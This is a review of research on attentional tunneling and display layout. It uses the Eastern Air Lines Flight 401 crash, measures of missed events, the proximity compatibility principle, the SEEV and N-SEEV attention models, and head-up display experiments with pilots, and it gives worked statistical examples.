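# Attentional Tunneling and Display Layout in Human Supervision of Automated Systems

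## What is attentional tunneling, and how is it measured?

Attentional tunneling means keeping attention on one display, task or hypothesis for longer than is justified, given the consequences of neglecting everything else. Some researchers call it "cognitive tunneling" or "cognitive capture". Most of the research comes from aviation, because pilots do a great deal of supervisory control, in which a machine carries out the task and a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Drivers of cars that steer themselves do the same kind of work, as do people watching AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using software, websites or other tools. People in this position often miss things that are in plain view, and the layout of their displays affects how often this happens.

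The standard example of attentional tunneling is the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 near Miami on December 29, 1972. *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the flight recorders to reconstruct the last eight minutes almost to the second. The crew was preparing to land at night when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's lens assembly and jammed it while putting it back, and the captain tried to help him. The second officer went below the cockpit floor to check the wheel through an optical sight, and a maintenance specialist on board later went down to help.

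The landing-gear light was unlit because both its bulbs had burned out. About 80 seconds after the captain's order, something disturbed the aircraft's pitch. The Board thought the captain might have leaned on the control wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. On this autopilot, a push of 15 or 20 pounds switched off the altitude hold but left the rest running, so the aircraft kept its nose angle but not its height. The only direct sign was that a small light and the letters "ALT" went out. Eastern did not let its crews fly in this mode, and they had little experience with it. Someone then reduced engine power, probably to slow down, and the aircraft began to sink. A half-second chime sounded at 1,750 feet, and nobody commented on it. A controller saw 900 feet on his radar display, asked how things were coming along, and got a routine answer. Seven seconds before impact, the first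 officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Of the 176 people aboard, 99 died in the crash and two died later of their injuries.

The altimeters and vertical speed indicators would have shown the descent the whole time. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor those instruments during the last four minutes of flight, while they were preoccupied with the landing-gear light.

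### The definition

Researchers usually cite the definition by the aviation psychologist Christopher Wickens. In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (2005), he defines tunneling as keeping attention on one source of information, one diagnosis or one task goal for "longer than optimal, given the expected cost of neglecting events on other channels" or of ignoring other hypotheses and tasks. Wickens and Alexander kept this wording in a 2009 paper that treated tunneling as a failure to manage and prioritize tasks.

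The part about expected cost is easy to read past, and a made-up example helps. Suppose an operator is repairing something and has to break off now and then to glance at the altimeter. Each glance costs one second of repair time, worth 1 unit. The aircraft starts to drift off its altitude once every 1,000 seconds on average, and each second of unseen drift costs 5 units. If the operator glances every T seconds, a drift goes unseen for T/2 seconds on average, and the total cost per second is roughly

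1/T + (1/1000) × 5 × (T/2)

This sum is smallest at T = 20 seconds, where it is 0.10 units per second. An operator who looks up only every two minutes loses about 0.31 units per second, three times as much, and is tunneling by Wickens's definition. When the same aircraft is high above the ground, a second of unseen drift causes a loss of 0.05 units instead of 5. The best interval then rises to 200 seconds, and two minutes of uninterrupted repair work is sensible.

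Whether an operator is tunneling therefore depends on the odds and the stakes at the time, not on the outcome. An operator can tunnel for two minutes without consequence, and one who divides attention well can still be looking elsewhere when a rare event occurs. Experimenters seldom know the odds and stakes well enough to calculate the best interval, so they use proxies, which do not all measure the same behavior.

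People can also tunnel on an interpretation of events rather than a display. In *Cognitive Tunneling, Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Design Issues and Scenario Interpretation Under Stress*, Bell, Facci and Nayeem (2005) include Flight 401 among accidents in which pilots held, or may have held, to one interpretation and disregarded the alternatives. On that reading, the crew fixated on the idea that they had a landing-gear problem in an aircraft that was otherwise flying itself.

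Wickens reviewed evidence for four conditions that produce tunneling: handling a fault (which fits Flight 401), complacency about automation, compelling three-dimensional displays, and the location of a head-up display. A head-up display (HUD) is a transparent display that puts information over the view ahead, so that a pilot can read speed and altitude without looking away from the runway. A head-down display is a conventional panel that the pilot must look down to read. The figures, lines and symbols on either display are called its symbology. Flight 401's crew missed information on head-down instruments, whereas the concern with a head-up display is that its symbology will hold a pilot's attention while something happens in the world behind it.

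### Related failures

Several related terms overlap with attentional tunneling, and authors do not always distinguish them. The closest is inattentional blindness, which Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, defines as failing to notice a clearly visible but unexpected event while attention is engaged elsewhere. *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*, a signal-processing paper with an application to pilots, classifies inattentional blindness and its auditory counterpart, inattentional deafness, as the two main variants of tunneling.

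Inattentional blindness does not seem to imply attentional tunneling. In its best-known demonstration, a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video of a basketball game and counted passes, as the experimenters had asked. Many failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Missing the gorilla did them no harm, so they did not attend to the ball for longer than was optimal, as tunneling would require.

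Tunneling also happens without complacency, that is, when operators are not trusting the automation too much. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, by Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, describes simulator experiments in which operators were at odds with what their automated system was doing. They gave nearly all their attention to resolving the conflict and neglected critical information, including alarms.

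Change blindness is a failure to notice that something differs from how it was a moment ago. For example, a mode label might change while a pilot who is scanning the panel at a good pace looks out the window. On the next pass, the pilot sees the new label but does not notice that it is new, even though nothing has held the pilot's attention for too long. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) uses the term more loosely, for any failure to notice an unexpected event.

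Automation complacency is poorer detection of faults when automation handles a task than when a person does it by hand. It usually occurs while the person is busy with other tasks. In a typical case, an operator who is steering by hand leaves the engine gauges to an automatic monitor and overlooks a fault that the monitor has also missed. The operator may be dividing attention reasonably, given how often the monitor has been right. Vigilance, by contrast, declines over time even without a second task. For example, a guard watching one screen catches most intruders in the first half hour and fewer in the second.

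Flight 401 fits the descriptions of both tunneling and complacency. The crew focused on the light for too long, and they also trusted the autopilot to keep the altitude; the NTSB wrote of overreliance on automatic equipment when other cockpit tasks become pressing. Strictly, identifying complacency requires a comparison with manual flying, which a single accident cannot provide. A decline in vigilance fits poorly, since the trouble began within a minute and a half of the order to engage the autopilot. In experimental data, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009, *Predicting the Unpredictable*) found that advanced cockpit displays made pilots miss more events, which they attributed to both tunneling and complacency.

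### Three measures and their gaps

Most experiments in this field stage an unexpected event, often called an off-nominal event in aviation papers, and observe how people respond. The miss rate is the share of these events that people fail to detect. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 studies from realistic flight simulators, with events such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in the flight path, or a warning light on the panel. On average, pilots missed 32% of these events.

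A miss rate depends on a deadline for noticing. The crew of Flight 401 noticed their descent seven seconds before they hit the ground, which a simple yes-or-no count would record as a detection. Wickens and colleagues tried to add real accidents to their data, but the pilots in nearly all the relevant reports eventually noticed the event, so the miss rate was useless and the accidents had to be left out. Their computer model of noticing counts an event as missed if the simulated eye has not reached it within 7.5 seconds. They acknowledge that they chose this figure only because it fitted earlier data.

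A miss alone also doesn't show why the person failed to respond. They may not have looked at the event, may have looked without noticing it, or may have noticed it and decided that something else came first. Missed alarms are also hard to interpret. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, which deals with air traffic control, treats a missing reaction to an alarm as almost impossible to interpret in some conditions. The NTSB found that Flight 401's crew did not hear the altitude chime. The Board inferred this, surely reasonably, from recordings showing that nobody mentioned the chime or corrected the altitude.

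Response time measures how long people took to respond to an event, which a miss rate does not, but it excludes people who never responded. If three of eight pilots fail to see an obstacle, the average covers only the five who saw it. A bad display that turned slow detections into misses would therefore improve the average. Response time also combines the time taken to notice the event, work out what it means and act on it, and tunneling may affect these differently. Very few of the studies that Wickens and colleagues collected reported response time, so they had to leave it out of their analysis.

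Eye tracking comes closer to the definition because it records how long people look at one thing. Ayala and colleagues slide a 10-second window along the recording and calculate the share of fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) that fall inside the cockpit. *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* counts a tunneling "bout" whenever a pilot's fixations stay entirely outside the cockpit for at least 10 seconds, meaning the pilot has stopped checking the instruments. *The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing* found that inexperienced pilots had more bouts, and spent more total time in them, when strong wind made the landing harder. But *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* found no significant change in the same measure when pilots had a second task, although simpler gaze measures did shift. Either the second task caused no tunneling, or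 it caused a kind that doesn't change where pilots look.

The 10-second limit is also the same whatever the stakes. In the worked example above, 10 seconds without a glance at the altimeter was too short to count as tunneling, even near the ground. Gaze direction is also an imperfect guide to what a person is taking in. This matters a good deal for head-up displays, where a speed readout and the runway can lie in the same direction. An eye tracker cannot distinguish a pilot who is reading the speed from one who is watching the runway through the readout.

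### One surprise per person

An unexpected event can surprise a participant only once. After an aircraft has rolled onto the runway during one landing, the participant will look for another on every later landing. Begault, Christopher and colleagues (2016), in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling*, note that this makes it hard to collect repeated measurements from the same person.

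Using pooled simulator data, Wickens and colleagues separated truly surprising events, always the first or only one in an experiment, from merely unexpected ones that came after an earlier failure. Pilots missed 50% of the truly surprising events outside the aircraft and 23% of the later ones. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both kinds, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. The displays may account for some of the gap for outside events, because more of the first-event studies used a flight-path display that itself increases misses. Even so, it would be unwise to treat a participant's second surprise as a repeat of the first.

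Each participant therefore contributes a single yes or no. The same person can't be surprised again with a second display, so experimenters have to compare separate groups, and differences between individuals add noise. The groups also tend to be small because professional pilots and simulator time are expensive. The 1980 runway experiment that raised concern about head-up displays, reported in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* by Fischer, Haines and Price, had eight airline pilots.

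Eight observers are very few for this purpose. If a display causes people to miss a certain event 10% of the time, the chance that all eight detect it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The experimenter would need 29 observers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. At 95% confidence, a result of no misses in eight is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 31%.

Comparisons between displays are even less reliable. Suppose two of eight pilots miss the event with a new display and none of eight miss it with the old one. If the displays made no difference, and two of the 16 pilots were going to miss the event anyway, both would be in the new-display group with probability (8 × 7)/(16 × 15), or 0.23. Counting the equally uneven result in the other direction doubles this to 0.47, so a split this uneven would occur by chance almost half the time. With groups of eight, if one group has no misses, the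 other needs at least five for the difference to be significant at the conventional 0.05 level on a two-sided test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between miss rates of 10% and 30%, an experimenter would need about 60 to 70 people in each group. "No significant difference in detection" is therefore a weak finding in this literature, and a reader should check the sample size before relying on it.

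Some researchers collect more data by telling participants what to listen or watch for, rather than surprising them. Begault and colleagues had people memorize sequences of numbers or colors on a touchpad while listening for a call sign in a stream of spoken numbers. The software rewarded success only on the visual task, to draw attention toward it, and the researchers defined tunneling as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected. Each of the ten people in the first experiment could complete 20 blocks of trials.

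*Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang et al., 2024) measured control errors. Eighteen military pilots kept a simulated aircraft level while turning their heads to hold a moving target inside a circle on a helmet-mounted display. They moved the stick the wrong way 2.8 times on average without the aiming task, 3.9 times with a large circle that took little effort, and 4.9 times with a small one. These differences are statistically solid with only 18 people because every pilot flew every condition. The study shows that aiming the head interferes with flying when pilots expect to do both tasks, but the connection to tunneling is less certain. The pilots were told to give the tasks equal priority, and the study could not establish what the best division of attention would have been.

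Pooling results from many experiments provides more data while keeping each event a surprise. Wickens and colleagues added up the events and misses across studies, so larger experiments counted for more, and accepted a looser significance threshold of 0.1 because there were few studies. Some conditions still had very little data. Their 50% miss rate for departures comes from one study of eight pilots; if each pilot met one event, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Pooled studies also differ in ways other than the feature being compared, as the flight-path displays in the first-event group illustrate, and adding more studies does not remove the resulting bias.

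## How does the distance between displayed items affect what people notice?

The main rule for arranging displays is the proximity compatibility principle, which Wickens and Carswell (1995) describe in *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*. Task proximity is the degree to which a person must use two pieces of information together. Display proximity is how close the two pieces are on the display, in distance or through shared color, shape or object. According to the principle, the two kinds of proximity should match, so information that people must combine should be close together, and information that they must read alone should be set apart from its neighbors.

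For example, an aircraft is more likely to stall, or lose lift, when it flies slowly, banks steeply or has its flaps up. To judge the danger, a pilot has to combine the readings for speed, bank angle and flap position, so the display should show them close together. When the pilot only needs to check the airspeed against a limit, the other two readings are a distraction.

Andre and Wickens (1989), in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, also consider people who watch several channels at once for unrelated reasons, as supervisors of automated systems often do. The proximity compatibility principle favors separate displays here too, because the information from the channels doesn't have to be combined. But separation also makes each display harder to reach, so the principle alone isn't enough to choose a layout for a supervisor.

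### Ways of creating proximity

When two items are closer together, the eyes travel less far between them, and the reader holds the first value in memory for less time before finding the second. Wickens and Vincow (1993), in *Spatial Layout of Displayed Information*, tested the effect of distance with tables of costs and amounts for utilities such as gas and electricity. Splitting the needed figures between two panels reduced accuracy only when people had to multiply or divide them. Wickens and Vincow concluded that searching for a figure interferes with the working memory needed for the arithmetic.

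When two items are within about one degree of each other (roughly half a thumb's width at arm's length), people tend to process both even if they want only one, which can slow their responses. In a 1974 experiment by Eriksen and Eriksen, people responded to a central letter by moving a lever left or right. They were slower when neighboring letters were assigned to the opposite movement, and the delay was longer when those letters were closer.

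Shared color groups items that are far apart, because a reader can search for one color and skip the rest. This is useful in a cockpit, where a pilot combines airspeed with some readings to navigate and with others to judge stability, and the airspeed indicator can't be next to all of them. But shared color also makes a single item harder to pick out from others of the same color.

A connecting line groups two items without moving or recoloring them, and it gives the eyes a path to follow. On a graph, the slope of the line also shows the difference between two values, so the reader doesn't have to subtract. However, each extra line adds clutter. Showing values in the same format also helps. Two numbers are easier to compare than a number and a bar because the reader doesn't have to convert either one.

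Two values are closest together when a single object shows both. An aircraft's attitude indicator, for example, shows both pitch (nose up or down) and bank with one moving horizon line. People tend to take in the features of an attended object together, and the object may have a feature that neither value has alone. If a rectangle's width shows how long a pump has run and its height shows the flow rate, its area shows the total volume pumped, which the operator can see without multiplying. However, the flow rate alone is harder to read because the whole shape draws the eye.

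### Tests with color, distance and cockpit layout

Andre and Wickens tested color and distance in three experiments on judging the probability of a stall. Students with no flying experience saw a set of dials for 1.5 seconds. Three dials showed airspeed, bank and flap setting, and the first two experiments added two blank dials as clutter. After the dials disappeared, the students were prompted for either the probability of a stall, on a scale from 1 to 10, or the value of one dial. About three-quarters of the prompts were for the probability of a stall.

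The effects of color followed the principle. Giving each relevant dial its own color slowed stall judgments compared with a monochrome display. Recall of bank and flaps tended to be faster, but recall of airspeed was worse because that dial was white like the blank ones. In the second experiment, coloring all three relevant dials magenta made recall of single values less accurate and improved stall judgments slightly, but not significantly. The third experiment compared the two color schemes without blank dials, and separate colors again helped recall. The advantage of a common color for stall judgments fell just short of significance.

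The results for distance did not fit the principle. In the experiments with blank dials, accuracy was generally best when the relevant dials were farthest apart and worst at the middle spacing. The average distance from the relevant dials to the blank ones was 9.5 cm in the close layout, 7.7 cm in the middle layout and 11.3 cm in the wide one, and errors rose as this distance shrank. Without the blank dials, spacing had no significant effect. This suggests that keeping relevant dials away from irrelevant ones matters more than keeping them near each other. However, Andre and Wickens proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on three layouts and 27 students. The task also measured recall of a dial that had just vanished, which differs somewhat from reading one that is still visible.

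*Pilot Performance and Eye Movement Activity with Varying Levels of Display Integration* (Stark, 2004) tested the principle in a cockpit simulator. Sixteen commercial pilots each flew 16 approaches to a mountain airport in Colorado. One layout had a small attitude display with separate round dials for airspeed, altitude and vertical speed. The other put those three readings on vertical scales inside a larger attitude display. Stark treated staying on the flight path as a task that requires combining information, and holding 140 knots as one that requires a single reading.

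The results broadly matched the prediction. Vertical path error averaged about 30 feet less with the integrated layout. On one segment of the easier approaches, pilots strayed 21 feet sideways with the integrated layout and 27 feet with the separated one. They held their airspeed better with the separated layout, averaging 140.12 knots, compared with 141.46 knots with the integrated layout.

This support is weaker than it looks. Stark reports the airspeed difference as significant at the 0.05 level, but the published test statistic gives a probability of about 0.053. The difference of 1.3 knots is also small in practice. On the harder approaches, the separated layout with a conventional background produced the lowest vertical error, contrary to the principle. The integrated display was also larger and used scales instead of dials, so the effect of distance is hard to isolate. The pilots expected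 both tasks, so the results don't show which layout would help them notice something unexpected.

### Information access effort

Information access effort is the time and effort it takes to move the eyes, head or hands to reach a piece of information. *Information Access Effort* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it should grow with the angle between two items. Within about 3 degrees, a person can take in both without moving their eyes. Up to 20 or 25 degrees, they only need to move their eyes, which takes a little effort. Beyond that, they have to turn their head, and eventually their body, so effort rises more steeply. On a screen 60 cm away, 3 degrees is about 3 cm, and the head starts to turn when the items are roughly 22 to 28 cm apart.

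People look more often when looking takes little effort, and rely more on memory when it takes more. Luo and Franchak (2025) describe experiments by Ballard and colleagues in which people copied a model made of several items. They could memorize four items in one look, but when free to choose, they copied one item at a time and kept looking back. Warden and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied more on memory as the angle between objects and workspace grew from 45 to 135 degrees. Memory works well enough for a model that stays the same, but a remembered altitude becomes wrong once the aircraft climbs or descends.

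Warden and colleagues ran their own test with students wearing an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual images to the wearer's view of the real world. The students fixed their eyes on the left edge of a virtual screen, and a two-digit number appeared 2, 16, 32 or 50 degrees to the right. In one task, they judged whether the number was above or below 45. In the other, they calculated the difference between the number and an earlier one.

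Contrary to the predicted curve, response times did not change significantly with distance in either task, and errors rose between 2 and 16 degrees but not at the larger angles, where people turned their heads more. The researchers suggest that at 16 degrees people moved only their eyes and sometimes did not see the number clearly, whereas turning their heads brought it fully into view.

Distance could still harm a supervisor's monitoring despite this result. The students had to find the number on every trial, so the experiment measured how distance affects a look that people can't skip. A busy operator can skip a look, and the concern is that the effort of looking farther makes this more likely. Warden and colleagues suggest that people avoid head movements because of the physical effort rather than the time. Stark's pilots could look where they liked, and they fixated the altimeter an average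 of 36 times when it was inside the main display, compared with 23 times when it was a separate dial. The change of format may explain some of that difference.

### The cost of clutter

Moving displayed items closer together reduces access effort but increases clutter, which Warden and colleagues call the scan-clutter trade-off. The trade-off is strongest when a designer overlays symbols on the outside view, because the eyes barely need to move but the symbols and the scene compete in the same place.

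Cardenas (2026), in *Effects of Head Mounted Display Clutter, Transparency, and Optical Distance*, distinguishes display clutter, which comes from the symbols, from scene clutter, which comes from the world behind them. The symbols and the scene can each make the other harder to see. Two common ways to measure clutter are object counts and feature congestion. The simpler method is to count objects and assume that each adds a fixed amount to search time. If each adds 40 milliseconds, 20 more symbols add 0.8 seconds. Feature congestion gives a high score to areas where items with many different features crowd together.

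Cardenas had 54 people steer a virtual speedboat around islands and floating debris while wearing a headset that showed navigation symbols. When the symbols were opaque, showing more of them led people to pass too close to hazards more often. In a separate experiment, showing more symbols helped people take shorter routes when the display appeared to be 2 meters away. Extra symbols can therefore help people navigate while making it harder to avoid hazards behind the symbols.

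The clutter measures above describe how long people take to find something they are looking for. People don't search for unexpected events, so clutter may affect how well they notice them differently. In *On the Go with AR*, Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in 24 people who walked along a corridor wearing augmented-reality headsets. On each of eight trials, participants looked for 12 glowing "gems", half real lamps and half virtual. Four trials had few virtual additions. On the other four, virtual surfaces covered about two-thirds of the walls, and some furniture had a virtual skin. On half the trials of each kind, participants also had to stay inside a virtual ring that moved at walking pace.

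A virtual model of Godzilla, 1.9 meters tall, stood in the same side passage on every trial. The experimenters did not mention it, but after each trial they asked whether the participant had seen anything noteworthy.

The denser scenery had no significant effect on how many gems people found, although they turned their heads more while searching. Of the 24 people, 16 reported seeing Godzilla, and they were more likely to first notice it on a trial with sparse scenery. A designer who tested only the search task would have missed this effect. The ring had a larger effect than the scenery, as only one person first noticed Godzilla while following the ring.

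The effect of density is less certain than the effect of the ring. Kim and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 5.33 for density, but no split of 16 people between two equally likely conditions gives that value. A split of 12 to 4 would give 4.0, and 13 to 3 would give 6.25. Both would be significant, so the conclusion may well stand. Godzilla was also virtual, so it may have blended in with the denser scenery. A real hazard, such as a cyclist, might stand out more.

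### The SEEV model

Distance is only one influence on where people look. The SEEV model, named for salience, effort, expectancy and value, combines four. As Wickens and colleagues describe it, the terms add together and each can have its own weight. The attraction of an area of the display is

A = a × salience − b × effort + c × expectancy + d × value

Here a, b, c and d are the weights. Salience is how strongly the area stands out from its background, so surrounding clutter can lower it. Effort increases with the distance the eyes must move. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to change there. Value is the priority of the task the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

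A made-up workstation has a main display, a map and a fault panel. All four weights are 1, each term runs from 0 to 1, and effort is measured from the main display. The fault panel serves the most important task (priority 1.0) and has a relevance of 0.7, so its value is 0.7. The operator has never seen a fault and expects none. Dividing each score by the total gives its share of attention.

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share |
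|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main display | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 55% |
| Map | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Fault panel | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5% |

Moving the fault panel closer lowers the effort of looking at it from 0.6 to 0.2. Its score rises to 0.6 and the total to 4.4, which gives it 14% of the operator's attention. The main display drops to 50% and the map to 36%. The move nearly triples the panel's share, but that share is still small. Even if looking at the panel took no effort, it would get only 17%. If the operator expected faults as often as changes on the main display, the panel would get 22% without being moved.

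Expectancy and value concern whether an area is worth looking at, but salience and effort can draw people toward it or away from it regardless. A good layout makes the most important areas conspicuous and easy to reach. SEEV describes where people look, which can differ from where they should look. In the earlier altimeter example, the expected loss was the probability of a drift multiplied by the harm it would cause, so a drift that never happened would justify no glances. SEEV adds expectancy and value instead, so it predicts some attention to an important area even if nothing ever changes there.

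The model has predicted routine scanning well. It accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots divided their looking time in three studies of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. These tests covered how pilots normally shift attention between instruments, which mostly involves expected events.

### Predicting what people miss

N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing) extends the model to single events. A simulated eye scans the display according to SEEV, making two fixations a second. An event with its own salience, expectancy and value then appears, and the program records how long the eye takes to reach it. That time depends partly on where the eye is when the event appears, so repeated runs give a range of times. An event counts as missed if the eye takes longer than the 7.5-second limit to reach it.

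The workstation example shows roughly how the share of fixations a panel receives affects how often people miss a fault there. In 7.5 seconds, the eye makes 15 fixations. If each has an independent 5% chance of landing on the fault panel, the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. With the panel closer and its share at 14%, the chance falls to 11%. N-SEEV also accounts for the event's ability to attract the eye and for nearby events being easier to reach. A modest change in where people look can greatly change how often they miss something.

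In NASA-funded work, Wickens and colleagues compared N-SEEV's predictions with the miss rates they had pooled from realistic flight simulators. They simulated three pairs of conditions, running each condition 1,000 times. Two of the pairs come from the comparisons described earlier. Among events that followed an earlier failure, pilots missed fewer outside the aircraft than inside the cockpit. Among events outside, they missed more of the complete surprises than of the later events. In the third pair, which compares types of display, pilots missed 55% of surprising events outside when using a display that draws the planned route as a path through the air, and 33% without it.

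The model predicted the direction of all three differences. All six predicted miss rates were within 14 percentage points of the observed ones, and four were within 7. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.73.

That correlation of 0.73 is uncertain because it rests on only six data points. A correlation that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The points also overlap, since the miss rate for later events outside appears in two of the pairs. The researchers note that the 7.5-second limit also gave the best correlation with the pooled miss rates, so the comparison is less independent than a true forecast. Still, the test shows that a model of scanning can give miss rates of about the right size.

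The model was weakest on expectancy. Pilots' miss rate was 27 percentage points higher for completely surprising events than for later ones, but the reported slope implies that the model predicted a gap of only about 10 points. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the uneven use of flight-path displays across the studies, mentioned earlier, could explain the discrepancy. They also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because pilots then learn that failures can happen, and lowering expectancy from 0.2 to 0 in a formula may not capture that change. If so, tests with events that people half expect will underestimate how often they miss completely surprising ones.

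The researchers also used N-SEEV to estimate miss rates for cockpit procedures that were still being planned. For a single pilot who had to monitor a display of nearby traffic, the model predicted a 52% miss rate for surprising events outside. The predicted rate rose to 83% when the pilot was also dealing with an engine failure, which the researchers simulated by narrowing the field of view. These are predictions, not measurements, but they are useful for choosing which procedures to test with real pilots.

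N-SEEV assumes that people notice an event once their eyes reach it. This is a reasonable simplification when displays are far apart, but it fails when they overlap. If a speed readout lies over the runway, moving between them takes almost no effort, and a single fixation reaches both. The model would then predict that a pilot reading the speed also notices an aircraft on the runway.

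## Do head-up displays make pilots miss events outside the aircraft?

Pilots using a head-up display sometimes miss an aircraft on the runway behind the symbols, or notice it late. The experiments that found this used events the pilots had no reason to expect. When pilots know what might appear, they usually notice it sooner with a head-up display than with a head-down one.

A head-up display (HUD) reflects an image off a sheet of glass in front of the pilot. Its optics make the symbols appear about as far away as the scene outside, so the pilot's eyes don't have to refocus. *The Role of Cognitive Switching in Head-Up Displays* (Fischer, 1979) put the angle between a cockpit panel and the outside view at about 45 degrees. It cited estimates that looking up from the panel, refocusing and reacting to the scene can take 2 to 5 seconds. A HUD avoids much of this delay, but its symbols overlap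 the scene.

Fischer tested whether the overlap itself was a problem. She briefly showed 12 airline pilots photographs of runways taken from the approach path, slides of HUD symbols, or the two superimposed. The pilots knew the questions in advance. For the photographs, they had to name the airport and say whether there was another aircraft in the sky. Adding the symbols did not reduce their accuracy on these questions, although adding the photograph made them about 5% less accurate at reading the symbols. Having to answer one question about the symbols and one about the photograph made no significant difference. The images were still and the pilots were not flying, but the experiment shows that people can find an aircraft in a scene overlaid with HUD symbols when they are looking for one.

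### The 1980 runway experiment

In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, Fischer, Haines and Price tested whether pilots would notice an aircraft they were not looking for. Eight airline pilots flew a Boeing 727 simulator through low visibility, turbulence and sudden wind changes. They made 18 approaches with a HUD that showed the aircraft's flight path and 13 with conventional instruments. The unexpected aircraft was a wide-body jet that appeared to be taxiing into takeoff position on the runway where they were about to land.

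With the HUD, pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond to the jet, compared with 1.75 seconds without it. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner, the aircraft gets about 560 feet closer in the extra 2.4 seconds. Two pilots never saw the jet when using the HUD. The same pilots flew more accurately with the HUD in every condition, both vertically and from side to side, so their flying would not have revealed the problem.

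This result started the debate over HUDs and attention, but it is weak evidence. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, points out that an experimenter had told two of the pilots about the jet. That left four usable trials with the HUD and two without. Even if both misses were in the HUD trials, that would happen 40% of the time if the displays made no difference.

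The two displays differed in format as well as location. The HUD had a modern format that combined several readings, while the panel had separate dials. Late in the approach, the HUD was also the most accurate guidance available, whereas pilots with conventional instruments could do better by looking outside, so they had a good reason to look at the runway sooner. A companion study, *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, fits this explanation. Seven of its eight 727 pilots kept flying by the HUD after descending below the clouds.

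Another result from the 1980 experiment suggests that a HUD does not always hold pilots' attention. On some approaches, a simulated fault in the radio guidance led the aircraft to one side of the runway. Seven of the eight pilots reported that they stopped using the HUD when the runway came into view, and they made the large correction needed to land. In a 1983 experiment with a nearly identical fault, pilots responded quickly and appropriately. A runway is larger than a jet sitting on it, and pilots coming out of cloud are already searching for the runway but have little reason to search for a jet.

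### Matching the two displays

Long ran an experiment that removed the differences in format and viewing distance, and he published it in a journal with his adviser, Wickens, in 1995. Thirty-two pilots flew approaches in front of a large screen that showed both the outside scene and the flight symbols. On half of the approaches, the symbols lay over the place where the runway would appear. On the other half, the same symbols were 13 degrees lower, in a dark area shaped like an instrument panel.

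Half the pilots used conformal symbology, which overlays the real object it represents and moves with it. Here the symbol was a runway outline, which lay over the real runway when shown head-up. The other pilots got their sideways guidance from a moving needle that did not match anything outside.

Each pilot flew 36 approaches over two days, and a jet taxied onto the runway only on the last one. The jet was clearly visible when the pilot came out of the clouds at 220 feet. At the assigned speed of 90 knots and a 3-degree descent, this left about 28 seconds before touchdown. Long measured the time pilots took to abandon the landing by applying full power and raising the nose.

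Pilots took longer to respond when the symbols were head-up, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.04). Format and viewing distance can't explain the delay, because Long had made them equal. The size of the delay is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported test statistic runs from almost no delay to nearly twice the one observed.

Long also excluded seven pilots from this analysis. One had taken part in a similar experiment and was not surprised. The other six said they did not abandon the landing as soon as they saw the jet, typically because they were waiting to see whether it would take off in time. Excluding these six is reasonable because the aim was to measure noticing, not judgment, but the exclusion relies on their own accounts. The remaining 25 all abandoned the landing, so the experiment shows that the HUD delayed their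 response but does not show that it made them miss the jet.

Long suggests that the delay was worse with the needle than with the runway outline. The difference between head-up and head-down came close to significance for the needle (p < 0.06) but not for the outline (p < 0.47). But the delay did not differ significantly between the two symbol types when tested directly, and only 11 pilots remained in the outline group. Conformal symbols may protect against this kind of delay, but Long's data can't establish that.

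The evidence that conformal symbols help with flying is better. In cloud, pilots stayed closer to the correct path when either type of symbol was shown head-up. Later in the approach, once the ground came into view, that advantage remained for the runway outline but not for the needle. Holding the right airspeed head-up also became harder at this point, probably because pilots had to read digits against a detailed background.

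Long's pilots also reported seeing the runway slightly sooner with head-up symbols, but this difference was not significant at the 0.05 level. On about a third of the approaches, the guidance led them to one side of the runway, which the instructions had warned might happen. The location of the symbols made no significant difference to how quickly they corrected, but the timing of these corrections was imprecise, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

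Long describes two earlier experiments with similar results. In 1991, Larish and Wickens also matched the format and viewing distance of the two displays. With the HUD, pilots responded faster to a general warning light but more slowly to an unexpected wind-shear warning and to an aircraft on the runway. In a 1993 follow-up with a more realistic simulator, the HUD again helped pilots detect an expected event. Pilots took an average of 22.5 seconds to respond to an aircraft on the runway with the HUD and 16.3 seconds without it, but this difference was not significant. Long thinks pilots took so long because they found the situation ambiguous, which would have added a lot of noise to the response times.

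A test in real aircraft gave the opposite result. Richard Newman, whose company ran the test for the US Federal Aviation Administration, described it to Long. Two-pilot crews flew approaches in a small twin-engine aircraft with a HUD in front of the left seat only. On some approaches, another aircraft was on the runway, and the pilots with the HUD noticed it significantly sooner than the pilots beside them.

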